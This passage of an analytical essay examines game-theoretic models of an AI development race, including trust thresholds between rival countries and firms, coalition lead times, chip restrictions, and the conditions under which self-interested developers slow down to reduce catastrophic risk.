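which is below 0, and so worse than mutual restraint, if q is greater than W/(W + D). If a disaster is as bad as winning is good, the danger has to exceed 50 percent. If a disaster is nine times as bad, 10 percent is enough, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1 percent is. The badness of losing appears nowhere in the condition, since nobody can lose to a rival that isn't building.

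Ash's fear affects how much trust is needed. If losing is as bad as winning is good and two racers are equally likely to win, as the post assumes, the threshold is (1 − q)W/(qD). When disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a danger of 20 percent gives a threshold of 44 percent. If losing is instead three times as bad as winning is good, the threshold rises to 62 percent, though the race is still an assurance game. With losing at its original value, the threshold is 81 percent at a danger of 12 percent, and at the 10 percent crossover a country needs complete certainty. So even in an assurance game, ordinary levels of trust are enough only when the danger is well above the crossover.

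Readers of the post raised a fair objection about W. A leader who expects AI to cure ageing may see winning as the difference between dying and living more or less forever, and would accept a lot of risk to win.

The value of q is also open to challenge, because the post uses the same q for a race and for a country building alone. A country whose rivals have all paused can take its time, and in the model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman a large lead makes the leader safer. If building alone carried a danger of 5 percent instead of 20, T would be positive and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again. The result therefore depends on the danger a developer would face with nobody chasing it. According to the post, Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk of disaster at 10 percent or more, but these overall figures don't separate the danger of the technology from the danger of rushing.

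Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game in three steps, each changing one payoff. The thresholds in the last column follow from their payoffs.

| Argument | R | T | P | S | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | none |
| A race increases several separate catastrophic risks | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | none |
| Winning may not bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
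| Cooperation, perhaps with deterrence, reduces the risks | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 33% |

They ask readers to rely only on the order of the payoffs, so the 33 percent is an illustration and no more.

In the first step, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point to dangers that remain even if researchers learn to align AI, such as misuse by whoever controls it and a preventive war by a rival that is losing the race. They lower only P because of these dangers. They could have lowered T as well, because a country that races alone runs most of the same risks, and that would have helped their case more.

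The step about dominance is the most persuasive. A developer may need AI many levels ahead of a rival's to overpower it, and the rival can prevent such a lead by stealing the developer's model, sabotaging its work or attacking its data centres. The final step is easier to reject. It adds two points to R because cooperation would make AI development safer, but someone who doubts that cooperation can work has no reason to accept them.

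Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also deny that p is fixed. They argue that a country that races persuades its rival that racing is necessary, so holding back makes the rival less likely to race. In 2025 they thought that no real race to AGI had begun. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) still find that China does not appear determined to race to superintelligence, though by then the idea of a race had taken hold in the United States. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open what a country should do if its rival is certain to race.

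Katzke and Futerman are more confident that a modest amount of trust is enough. They argue that racing to superintelligence is so dangerous that mutual restraint is far better than mutual racing, and that this large difference lowers the threshold. In their example, R = 10, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, which gives a threshold of one ninth. (Judging by their text, their table swaps T and S.)

In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, however, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States refrains, and considers that outcome just as bad. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a state concerned only with its own survival would build. Such a state would hold back only if the chance of China building were below 10 percent, which is a trust threshold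 of 90 percent.

The two examples differ in how much racing helps against a rival that is also racing. In the table, it raises the payoff only from 0 to 1, while mutual restraint is worth 10. In the second example, the United States is so close to finishing that building first removes the Chinese threat. A country that is sure of winning needs far more trust to hold back than one facing a long and dangerous contest, so an agreement may be easier to reach while the outcome is still uncertain.

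In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by the American research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries deciding whether to race to AGI. If the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk of hurrying, both countries speed up. If it doesn't, they may still speed up, but cooperation becomes more stable. The model assumes that exactly one of the two countries will build AGI, so the alternative to racing is a slower and safer route to it. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also published by RAND, Root (2026) finds that adding shared catastrophic risks to such a model could create conditions for cooperation.

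The formulas of Roussel and colleagues make it possible to see how quickly the answer changes with beliefs. They assume that a racing winner loses control of its superintelligence 15 percent of the time. C is the cost of that disaster, measured against a safe victory worth 1. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, with fairly little uncertainty about the technology, the formulas imply:

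| Cost of a disaster (C) | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 2 | Hold back if trust is at least 79% |
| 3 | Hold back if trust is at least 48% |
| 5 | Hold back if trust is at least 20% |
| Above 8.9 | Hold back, whatever the rival does |

The size of the prize matters just as much. If the loser of a safe race got half as much as the winner instead of nothing, the threshold at C = 2 would fall from 79 to 20 percent.

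The race looks like a prisoner's dilemma to people who think disaster is unlikely even if the winner is careless, or that winning is worth nearly any risk. It looks like an assurance game to people who think a lone racer would be in serious danger, or that the losers would do quite well anyway. Watching what developers do cannot settle which game it is, because distrustful players race in both.

### Many rivals, and honest mistakes

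The same two-thirds threshold is much harder to reach with more rivals. Suppose a developer has five rivals, and a slowdown fails if even one of them races. If they decide independently and each holds back with probability p, all five hold back with probability p⁵. To meet the threshold, p has to be about 92 percent. With ten rivals, it has to be about 96 percent. Even a developer that is 80 percent confident that each of its five rivals will hold back should put the chance that all five do at only about a third.

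The other five face the same problem, so a slowdown among six developers rests on thirty separate judgements of one developer by another.

However, rivals don't decide independently, and this can help. Suppose everyone expects Congress to pass a law that has a 70 percent chance of binding all six developers. Each developer then needs to bet only on the law, and 70 percent is enough. The law works even if the developers trust each other no more than before.

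Good intentions are not enough either. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe a problem they call the unilateralist's curse, which arises when several parties share a goal and each can take a step that affects them all. Each party judges for itself whether the step would do more good than harm, and sometimes gets it wrong. Because any party can act alone, the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic about the step, who is also most likely to have overestimated its benefits.

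Suppose six developers are each considering whether to train a new kind of model that is in fact unsafe, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 percent. Over ten such decisions, the chance of at least one mistake is about 95 percent. This is true even if all six are honest, careful and fully committed to holding back from anything dangerous.

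If no developer may go ahead unless at least one other also judges the model safe, the chance of a mistake falls from 26 to about 3 percent. Requiring all six to agree would make that chance negligible, but a single pessimist could then block a safe and useful model. If each developer also has a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging a safe model dangerous, requiring unanimity would block 26 percent of the safe ones.

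These figures assume that the developers' errors are unrelated. If all six relied on the same test, an error in it would mislead them all. The risk of at least one going ahead would then be closer to 5 percent than 26, but a second opinion would add little information.

### Must everyone join?

The 92 percent figure assumes that one racing developer ruins the slowdown for everyone. If a slowdown could survive one holdout among the five rivals, a developer would need only 77 percent trust in each of them. If it could survive two, the developer would need only 59 percent.

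This tolerance also gives developers a reason to hold out. If the slowdown works without one developer, each would like to be the one that races ahead while still enjoying the safety, so several may hold out even if the slowdown can tolerate only one. More trust then makes the problem worse because, as Askell and colleagues note, in games where each party prefers to do the opposite of the other, trusting a rival more reduces the incentive to cooperate.

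Whether it can afford any depends largely on its lead. Suppose the coalition is L months ahead of the best holdout, and the holdout keeps going at full speed. If the coalition slows to a fraction v of full speed, the holdout catches up after

L / (1 − v) months.

The coalition can use up its lead of L months by stopping completely (v = 0) for L months or by working at half speed for 2L months. Whichever pace it chooses, it reaches any given capability L months later than it would have by racing.

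If Amodei is right that the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, the American companies could stop together for about that long before the Chinese ones caught up, or go at half speed for one to two years. That is longer than the few months available to a single company, so a purely American agreement would be worth having. But it would provide only the low end of the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk, and far less than the many years that Lifland wants.

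Open-weight models make the strength of the most capable holdout more important than the number of holdouts. Developers of these models publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with enough chips can run the model and build on it. If the leading Chinese developer published its best model, the coalition's lead of 6 to 12 months over that developer would become its lead over nearly everybody. Persuading weaker developers to join would then gain very little time.

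The real margin may be longer or shorter than the lead. It is longer if the danger begins beyond today's frontier, because the holdout then has further to go before it endangers anyone. Followers may also slow down once they have no leader to copy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite the view that advancing the frontier is harder than catching up to it, partly because a follower can train its model on a stronger model's outputs.

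A coalition could suddenly lose its lead if its models were stolen. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies in 2025 at about level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where level 5 can withstand the best-resourced state attackers. A coalition that wants to use its lead time for safety therefore has to spend part of it guarding its models.

### Holdouts that need the coalition's chips

A coalition can make its lead last longer by slowing the holdout. If the holdout is held to a fraction h of full speed and the coalition goes at a fraction v, the holdout catches up after L/(h − v) months, where L is the lead in months at full speed. If the coalition goes at least as fast as the holdout, the holdout never catches up. With a nine-month lead and a holdout slowed to half speed, the coalition could stop for 18 months instead of nine, go at quarter speed for three years, or go at half speed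 indefinitely.

The obvious way to slow a holdout is to restrict its supply of chips, because frontier training needs large numbers of advanced chips and the American government already restricts their export to China. In Gan's model, progress depends on the square root of the computing power used for research, so the coalition would have to remove three quarters of a holdout's computing power to halve its speed. The holdout would keep any chips already delivered. Better algorithms, and training methods that spread the work over many smaller data centres, would also weaken the restriction over time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see the same limit in plans to deter racing by threatening data centres. This option is open mainly to governments, so a coalition of only AI companies would usually lack it.

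Restricting chips can also harm diplomacy, because the holdout may conclude that the coalition wants to win rather than slow down, and may trust it less when it later proposes an agreement.

Some holdouts would race even if they trusted the leader to hold back. In a case that Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion," the leader holds back and the state behind races, each regardless of what the other does. This happens in their model at C = 2 when the leader's advantage is slightly larger than the boost a state gets from racing. Racing raises the weaker state's chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent, which it considers worth the risk of disaster. Assurances that the leader will hold back don't dissuade it, because the leader's restraint gives it the opportunity to get ahead.

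If the loser of a safe race got half of what the winner gets, the weaker state in this example would do better by holding back. But it would then have to trust the leader to share the prize, as with a windfall pledge, as well as to hold back.

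## When would self-interested rivals hold back on their own?

The trust thresholds above come from games in which each developer chooses only once. If developers can keep adjusting their speed, each can hold back on the condition that the other does too. This might sustain a slowdown without a treaty or regulator, even between companies that care only about profit.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh work out when the two self-interested firms in their model would hold back on their own. Safety again advances at speed g, and the risk of disaster can grow as the frontier gets further ahead of safety.

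### Two prices for slowing down

A firm's profit depends on both firms' capabilities:

profit = e^(a × own capability − b × rival's capability)

Each firm's profit grows at rate a while it races and shrinks at rate b while its rival races. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a is larger than b, so both firms earn more if they advance together. Development costs nothing in their model, so danger is the only reason to go slowly. Each firm discounts future profits at rate r.

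Suppose the two firms start level with each other and with safety. If both pace, their profits grow at rate g(a − b) without risk, and each firm's future profits are worth 1/(r − g(a − b)) per unit of current profit. If both race, profits grow faster, at rate a − b, but the risk rises as they get further ahead of safety.

To compare the two, Fudenberg and Koh convert the mounting danger into a single number, the effective hazard. This is the constant rate of disaster that would make mutual racing worth exactly as much as it is worth under the real, changing rate. If M is the value of mutual racing per unit of current profit, then

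effective hazard = 1/M − (r − a + b).

Profits grow (1 − g)(a − b) faster when both firms race than when both pace. Both firms prefer racing together if the effective hazard is lower than this difference, because the extra growth is then worth the danger, and prefer pacing together if it is higher.

If a firm's rival will race no matter what, the firm loses growth of (1 − g)a by slowing down, because it gives up the profit from its own progress while its rival's progress hurts it as much as before. A leader in this position gains from slowing down only if the effective hazard is above (1 − g)a.

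These two prices divide the possibilities into three ranges. Fudenberg and Koh mostly study equilibria in which each firm looks only at where capabilities and safety now stand, and ignores how they got there. For equilibria of this kind, they find:

| Effective hazard | Both always race | Both pace |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(a − b) | Equilibrium | Cannot last |
| Between the two | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
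| Above (1 − g)a | Not an equilibrium | Equilibrium |

Fiercer rivalry (a higher b) lowers the first cutoff and leaves the second unchanged. When each firm's progress comes mostly at the other's expense, the two gain little by racing together, so even a small danger makes them prefer to pace. But a firm that slows down alone still loses just as much. Fiercer rivalry therefore widens the range between the cutoffs, where the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

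### A worked example

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle range with a = 2, b = 1, r = 3, g = 0.5 and an effective hazard of 0.9, which falls between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. The unit of time is arbitrary, but setting it to ten years makes the rates easier to picture. Racing raises a firm's profit by 20 percent a year, a racing rival lowers it by 10 percent a year, and firms discount the future at 30 percent a year. The effective hazard is 9 percent a year, and the cutoffs are 5 and 10 percent.

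When the two firms start level, both prefer mutual pacing, which is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.400 per unit of initial profit, to mutual racing, which is worth 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9) = 0.345.

Now put one firm slightly ahead, by 0.1, which is a year's progress at full speed. This leader is exactly level with safety. If it slows to safety's speed while the follower keeps racing, the follower draws level after two years. The value of the slowdown to the leader depends on what the follower does next:

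| Leader | Follower | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Races at once | Races, and never catches up | 0.345 |
| Slows down | Catches up, then slows down too | 0.370 |
| Slows down, then races again | Catches up and keeps racing | 0.340 |

This is a simple example of the trust problem. The leader would prefer the outcome in the second row, but it can't bring that about alone. If it slows down and the follower doesn't, it gains two safe years but loses its lead, and it would have done better to race from the start.

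The leader does not need much trust, however. By the trust-threshold reasoning, it should slow down if it thinks the follower is at least 17 percent likely to do the same. This is far below the two-thirds threshold in the earlier assurance game because the leader can see what the follower does and return to racing if the follower does not slow down. Misplaced trust therefore lowers the leader's payoff by only about 1.5 percent.

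The threshold rises quickly with the lead. It is 48 percent at a lead of 0.2, and above about 0.29 the leader does better by racing forever than by waiting, even if it is certain that the follower would join in. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, a bigger lead instead makes the leader more careful, because it can spend part of its lead on safety and still win. In the model used here, the leader has to give up its whole lead before the shared slowdown begins.

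*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that in January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor joined. Firms in the middle range would say the same, but so might firms that simply want to sound responsible.

### When the danger is too small to matter to the firms

In the lowest range of danger, the firms have no trust problem to solve, because both prefer to race. With the example's numbers, they would keep racing under a constant danger of 4 percent a year, which adds up to about one chance in three of disaster within a decade. Everyone else might reasonably object to that risk. If the firms also discount the future heavily enough, promises and threats don't help either. Fudenberg and Koh prove that two firms that are level with each other then race forever in every equilibrium, including those in which a firm's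 choices depend on the whole history.

Fast-growing profits make this range larger. Suppose that a year of racing doubles a firm's profit, that a racing rival takes away half of that growth, and that safe development is half as fast as racing. The cutoffs then correspond to a 16 percent and a 29 percent chance of disaster per year. Below 16 percent, firms that care only about profit will not pace at all. I would not read these figures as estimates for real companies, because no firm's profits double every year forever, and with such growth the formulas work only if firms discount the future at more than 35 percent a year. But the direction of the effect is right. The more a firm earns from each step forward, the greater the danger must be before it stops racing.

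Even firms that cooperate may not choose the safest path. When the hazard is constant and moderate, and the firms are patient enough, Fudenberg and Koh construct an equilibrium in which two firms take turns racing while the other waits. Both earn more than they would by pacing, but they accept a risk of disaster that pacing would avoid. An agreement between companies to slow down would serve the companies first and protect the public only as far as their interests coincide.

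### Why the leader may have to let its follower catch up

In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind always races, because its profit grows with its own capability and catching up doesn't add to the danger. The leader advances at the same rate as safety, or pauses if its capability is already too far ahead of safety. Once the firms are level, either would push the frontier forward by going faster, so both have a reason to hold back.

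This is a problem for anyone who hopes that a leading company or country can slow down and stay ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's equilibrium, the shared slowdown starts when the follower catches up, whereas in the earlier calculations a coalition's slowdown ended at that point. The difference is whether the follower then slows down too or races ahead. A leader that expects the follower to race ahead has no reason to wait for it.

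A leader that starts ahead of safety may race a little further before it pauses. If safety is too far behind, the leader never pauses, because safety would take so long to catch up, with the danger persisting meanwhile, that racing on is more profitable. In the worked example, the threshold for two evenly matched firms is a lead of about 0.65 over safety, which safety would need 13 years to close. Under the same pacing strategy, both firms prefer to pause below this threshold and race forever above it. Firms that would have paused voluntarily at a moderate distance from safety may therefore refuse to do so later, when the danger is greater.

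### The threat of going back to racing

Once both firms are pacing, each is deterred from breaking away because the other will race after it. In the example, a firm that breaks away for good gives up a future worth 0.400 for one worth 0.345. If it breaks away briefly and then waits, the other firm catches up.

Under a harsher punishment, which game theorists call a grim trigger, both firms pace until either departs from the agreed path, and then both race forever. Fudenberg and Koh show that this sustains permanent pacing whenever both firms value pacing at least as much as mutual racing. With the profit formula above, this again requires an effective hazard of at least (1 − g)(a − b). So in their model the harsher punishment makes permanent pacing no easier to sustain than the milder one, in which the follower races only until it catches up. The milder punishment seems preferable in practice,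 because a mistake or false alarm need not end all cooperation.

A threat deters only if the firm making it would carry it out. Against a rival that always races, giving up one unit of capability lowers a firm's profit at every later date by a proportion that depends on a. In return, it reduces the accumulated danger by at most the highest possible hazard divided by 1 − g. As long as the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)a, the loss is at least as large as the gain, so a firm whose rival has started racing will race too. The threat is therefore believable for the same reason that slowing down alone is unattractive.

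If the effective hazard is above (1 − g)a, a leader would sometimes prefer to slow down, so the threat to race forever is no longer credible. But in that case, pacing doesn't depend on the threat.

In Han, Pereira and colleagues' model, tit-for-tat failed in short races because the unsafe developer gained a decisive head start in the first round. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms see each other's speed immediately, so a firm that breaks away gets no head start, and neither firm can win the race outright. The threat of retaliation weakens if rivals notice a breakaway late, and a long enough delay can make pacing unsustainable.

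A firm that pauses still has some protection, because a rival that has raced ahead would also lose its profits in a disaster and so has its own reason to let safety catch up. Fudenberg and Koh use this to calculate an upper limit on the probability of disaster by any given date, in any equilibrium. The limit holds only if safety moves at more than half of racing speed and firms discount the future at a rate above a.

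### Faster safety work and more patient firms

When safety progresses faster, firms that keep to its speed give up less growth. Racing also becomes less dangerous, which gives firms less reason to hold back. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the first effect is at least as strong as the second. If safety in the example moved at 0.75 instead of 0.5, the effective hazard would fall from 0.9 to about 0.54, but the cutoffs would fall further, to 0.25 and 0.5. The firms would move from the middle range to the top one, where it is no longer an equilibrium for every firm to race.

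Safety research can't always get rivals to hold back. If danger rises in proportion to how far the firms are ahead of safety research, and rises slowly enough, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can. The two firms would then pull ahead of it so gradually that racing carries little risk.

Patience helps rivals hold back because the worst danger in a race comes late. An impatient firm gives little weight to what happens after the first few years, while the extra profits from racing arrive at once. Lowering the discount rate in the example from 3 to 2 raises the effective hazard from 0.9 to about 1.12, above the upper cutoff of 1. If the danger were the same at every distance above safety, patience would change neither the cutoffs nor the effective hazard.

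Investors have some influence over the pace even if they never mention safety. Shareholders who want quick returns push a company towards racing, and a company that needs to raise money every few months may act impatiently whatever its managers believe.

### The "suicide region"

A model first posted in December 2025 leads to nearly the opposite conclusion. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, describes two players, each of which can deploy AGI first and so end the game. The AGI is safe with probability s, in which case the first player takes a prize V. Otherwise a catastrophe costs each player C. Deployment costs I. If the second player gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are:

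- deploying first: sV − (1 − s)C − I
- coming second: −(1 − s)C

The difference between the two payoffs is sV − I. The loss from the catastrophe appears in both and cancels out, so its size doesn't affect whether a player prefers to be first.

Suppose the prize is 100, deployment costs 10 and has a 50% chance of being safe, and a catastrophe lowers each player's payoff by 200. The expected payoff is −60 for deploying first and −100 for coming second, so each player rushes to deploy even though it expects deployment to leave it worse off. If the catastrophe lowers each payoff by 400 instead, the expected payoffs fall to −160 and −200, but deploying first is still better by 40.

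Tan's "suicide region" is the range of prizes large enough to make players rush but too small to justify the risk. It runs from 20 to 220 in this example, and from 20 to 420 with the worse catastrophe. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, which presents the argument in plain language, places the United States and China in this region now. That placement is a judgement about the sizes of the prize and the catastrophe, which nobody has measured.

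A worse catastrophe can speed up the race if each developer considers itself the safer one. Suppose each thinks its own AGI would be safe with probability 50 percent and its rival's with probability 40 percent. The advantage of going first then rises from 40 to 60 if a catastrophe would mean a loss of 200, and to 80 if it would mean a loss of 400. Tan calls this increase, which arises because each developer trusts itself more than its rival, a "saviour premium".

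The algebra is correct, but both payoffs apply only if somebody deploys now. If neither player deploys, there is no prize and no catastrophe, so each gets 0. That is better than −60, and better than deploying anywhere in the suicide region, which Tan defines as the range where deployment is worth less than 0. If both players can hold back, they are in an assurance game.

If two racers are equally likely to be first, each can expect −80 from a race. Their trust threshold is then 25 percent when the catastrophe means a loss of 200, and 11 percent when it means a loss of 400. So a worse catastrophe makes restraint easier, as long as each player thinks there is some chance that the other will hold back. The cancellation affects only the comparison between racing and slowing down alone.

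Tan leaves out mutual restraint because the race is already under way and Tan's model takes the rival's acceleration as given. Fudenberg and Koh would mostly agree if the rival were certain to race, since racing is then the best reply below their upper cutoff. But they treat the rival's behaviour as something each firm can influence.

Several other assumptions push the two models apart:

| | Tan | Fudenberg and Koh |
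|---|---|---|
| Choice | One irreversible deployment | A speed that firms can change at any time |
| Loser's reward | Close to nothing | Continuing profits |
| Effect of waiting on the danger | None, because the rival deploys | The frontier stays safe while the leader waits |
| Response to a rival that breaks away | Too late | Racing after it |

Which model fits better may depend on the stage of the race. Fudenberg and Koh's seems closer as long as developers release a series of AI systems and earn money from each. Tan's would be closer if one final step gave the developer who took it permanent control over everyone else, because there would be no later profits to protect and no way to punish that developer. Developers who expect such a step could also become harder to restrain well before they reach it.

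Tan expects both voluntary pauses and "warning shots" (limited disasters that alarm everybody) to fail because they leave the payoffs unchanged. By the calculation above, however, a warning shot could still help by lowering the trust threshold.

Tan's own remedies change the payoffs directly. One is to share the prize, which removes the reason to rush in the example once the second player receives more than 40 percent. The other is a deposit that a developer loses if it deploys without independent safety certification. The deposit would have to be twice each player's loss from the catastrophe to align the decision with the players' joint interest. Tan concedes that nobody could post that much against global ruin, but a smaller deposit would still discourage some deployments.

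### What a two-firm model leaves out

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model know how dangerous each level of capability is and exactly how far safety has progressed. If one real developer thinks safety has reached 0.3 and the other thinks it has reached 0.2, the first can advance its capability to 0.3 in good faith, but the second will think the first is breaking away and start racing.

In the model, the speed of safety progress, g, is also outside the firms' control. In reality, a firm that slows down can move chips and people into safety research, which would raise g and make the slowdown easier to sustain.

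Self-interested rivals might hold back if there are only two firms and nobody else can enter. If newcomers could enter, the leaders would have to let one after another catch up, and each would take some of their profit. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, they put more of it into speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. If the market is large enough, firms in the model race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off.

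UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model in which a firm that convincingly commits to slower and safer development should lead its competitors to slow down as well, and all of them can end up better off. Fudenberg and Koh's model is less encouraging about a lone slowdown, because a follower races until it has caught up, whatever the leader promises. The commitment has to be convincing in both models, and a company that can reverse its policy next month will struggle to make a convincing one.

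Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model care only about profit, so a disaster matters to them only because it ends their profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms would find it easier to pace if they also cared about the harm to everyone else. Executives and employees presumably care about surviving. But some of them also want to build AGI themselves, or believe that a rival's victory would itself be a disaster, and those motives could keep a company racing even after profit no longer justified it.

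## Does it help if rivals can see each other's progress?

In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the threat of retaliation works because each firm sees immediately when the other speeds up. Real developers know much less about each other's progress. A company can train a model and use it internally for months before outsiders learn how capable it is.

If developers could see more of each other's progress, they could catch a rival that broke a promise to slow down. But they might also discover that they are behind, or that the race is very close, and cut corners on safety as a result.

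### A head start before anyone notices

In an extension of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh add a deployment lag, L, the time between when a firm builds a capability internally and when its rivals can observe it. A new capability earns no profit and creates no danger until the lag has passed. Each firm knows its own progress up to the present, but knows its rival's progress only up to time L ago.

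Suppose both firms have been pacing and one starts racing in secret. It gains on its rival at a rate of 1 − g, so it leads by L(1 − g) when the rival finds out. The rival then races too, but it never closes the gap because both are at top speed.

With a constant hazard h, racing in secret is worth

B(L) = (1 − e^(−kL))/k + e^(−kL)/m

to the cheater, where k = r − a + bg + h and m = r − a + b + h. The left-hand term covers the time before the rival notices, and the right-hand term covers the open race that follows. B rises with L, so a longer lag always makes cheating more attractive.

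Whether pacing can survive the lag depends on how dangerous racing is:

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(a − b), pacing is not an equilibrium at any lag, because both firms prefer to race anyway.
- If it is at or above that level, but the hazard always stays below (1 − g)a, pacing is an equilibrium only up to a critical lag.
- If the effective hazard is at least (1 − g)a, pacing is an equilibrium at every lag.

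If the firms start level, joint racing is an equilibrium at every lag, even in the most dangerous range. A firm that slows down alone does nothing to reduce the danger, because its rival's models still set the frontier. The earlier result that always racing is not an equilibrium in that range used a stricter test, which required racing to be each firm's best choice from every position, including when it is ahead.

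Take the values used before (a = 2, b = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5) with a constant hazard of 0.9. Cheating is worth

B(L) = 0.4167 − 0.0718 e^(−2.4L)

and pacing is worth 0.4. The two are equal at a lag of about 0.61.

The lag also affects a firm that keeps its promise while its rival cheats. If such a firm starts racing as soon as it finds out, the model gives these values:

| Lag | Cheating against an honest rival | Being cheated | Trust threshold |
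|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.345 | 0.345 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.360 | 0.316 | 42% |
| 0.2 | 0.372 | 0.297 | 63% |
| 0.3 | 0.382 | 0.284 | 77% |
| 0.61 | 0.400 | 0.265 | 100% |

The thresholds come from the formula for two developers who each choose to pace or race, with payoffs of 0.400 for mutual pacing and 0.345 for mutual racing. With no lag, a developer can try pacing without risk because it can respond to cheating immediately. At a lag of 0.3, it needs to be 77 percent confident that its rival will pace too. Beyond 0.61, a developer does better by cheating even if its rival is certain to pace, so secrecy turns an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

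Even if its rival never found out, a firm that cheated would earn only about 4 percent more than by pacing. The honest firm has more at stake, because at the critical lag, being cheated leaves it with 23 percent less than it would have had in an open race.

These lags are in the model's units of time, not months. If a unit is ten years, as in the earlier illustration, the critical lag is about six years, and hardly any real secret would last that long. If a unit is one year, the critical lag is about seven months, but firms would then have to discount future profits at 300 percent a year. The critical lag also rises quickly with the hazard, from 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6 to 0.35 at 0.8 and 1.5 at 0.99.

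The results also depend on the assumption that a hidden model has no effect until release. A developer could use a hidden model to speed up its own research, so its lead might grow faster than the formula allows. But a dangerous model can also cause harm inside the company that built it, which gives a cheater a reason for caution that the analysis leaves out.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress before release, for example through an outside evaluator who works within the company. Revealing it makes an equilibrium without racing possible, but the firms could still race.

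### When stopping is permanent

Fudenberg and Koh reach a more complicated conclusion about visibility in *Racing to Ruin*. They model two firms that each advance at full speed until they stop, and a firm that stops can never start again. The danger comes from building more capable systems, so it disappears once both firms have stopped. Both can keep earning money from what they have already built.

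Fudenberg and Koh first assume that each firm sees immediately when the other stops. They show that the frontier then ends up between the point where a monopolist would stop and the higher point where a firm would stop if it kept wrongly believing that its rival was about to stop. Such a firm overestimates what it can gain by continuing, because it expects to pull ahead of a rival that in fact keeps up. It stops only when the danger outweighs even this overestimated gain.

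Neither firm goes past the upper point, because a firm left alone there would want to stop. Each firm therefore knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and stop too. This reasoning would fail if the firms could not see each other stop.

Perfect visibility can still leave a lot of danger. In one of the paper's examples, a firm's profit grows as its product improves and as it takes market share from its rival. For two firms that are level, a further unit of progress raises profit at a rate of 0.3 through the better product and 0.5 through market share. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows as the firms advance. The formulas imply:

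| Stopping point | Hazard when firms stop | Chance of disaster before then |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms bind themselves to a common date | 0.30 | 22% |
| Monopolist (lower limit) | 0.43 | 44% |
| Firm that expects its rival to stop (upper limit) | 0.80 | 78% |

In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh plot for this case, both firms advance to the upper limit. The gap between 22 and 78 percent comes from market share. Each firm counts the share it would take from the other as a gain, but neither takes any when both advance together.

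The result also depends on the danger ending when the firms stop. If a powerful system stayed dangerous after it was built, the growth of the danger would restrain firms, rather than its current level. Firms that already faced a severe but steady danger would have little future left to protect, so they would race for longer.

### Slow news and stubborn rivals

Now suppose that a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. Until then, it can't tell whether the rival is still racing or has already stopped. During the delay, a firm that stops first keeps losing profits to its rival, and the danger continues.

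Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a case so dangerous that each firm would want to stop immediately if the other did. The hazard rate is 1, meaning a 63 percent chance of disaster per unit of time, and the firms discount the future at a rate of 0.1. Each firm gets a payoff of 10 if both stop immediately and 1.18 if both race forever. A firm that stops while its rival races forever gets 0.74.

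If the average delay is longer than

(h − a + b)/(ra),

which is 15 units here (a = 0.5 and b = 0.25), racing forever is an equilibrium and disaster is certain to come eventually. With a shorter delay, every equilibrium has both firms stopping at some point. A more dangerous technology allows a longer delay, while impatience or faster-growing profits require a shorter one.

Even then, each firm would rather stop second, because it can keep advancing until it learns that the other has stopped. If firms learn this quickly, holding out gains them little, and the danger of both continuing soon outweighs that gain. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when monitoring is fast enough, the firms overshoot the upper limit on average by an amount roughly proportional to the delay in learning that the other has stopped.

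*Racing to Ruin* then drops the assumption that both firms are certain to be rational, so each may be a "crazy" type that never stops. The paper uses "trust" to mean the probability that the rival is rational. This is narrower than the probability that the rival will hold back, because even two rational firms may race out of fear of each other. A developer that thinks there is no danger would look just like the crazy type to its rival.

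In the same example, with an average delay of 2 units, the outcome depends on trust as follows:

| Trust | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 8.7% | Both firms race forever in every equilibrium |
| 8.7% to 17.4% | Rational firms may stop immediately or may race forever |
| Above 17.4% | Stopping immediately remains possible, and the chance that two rational firms race forever is limited |

At 50 percent trust, that chance is at most 4.4 percent. The thresholds are low because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing, so they are a poor guide to how much trust real developers need.

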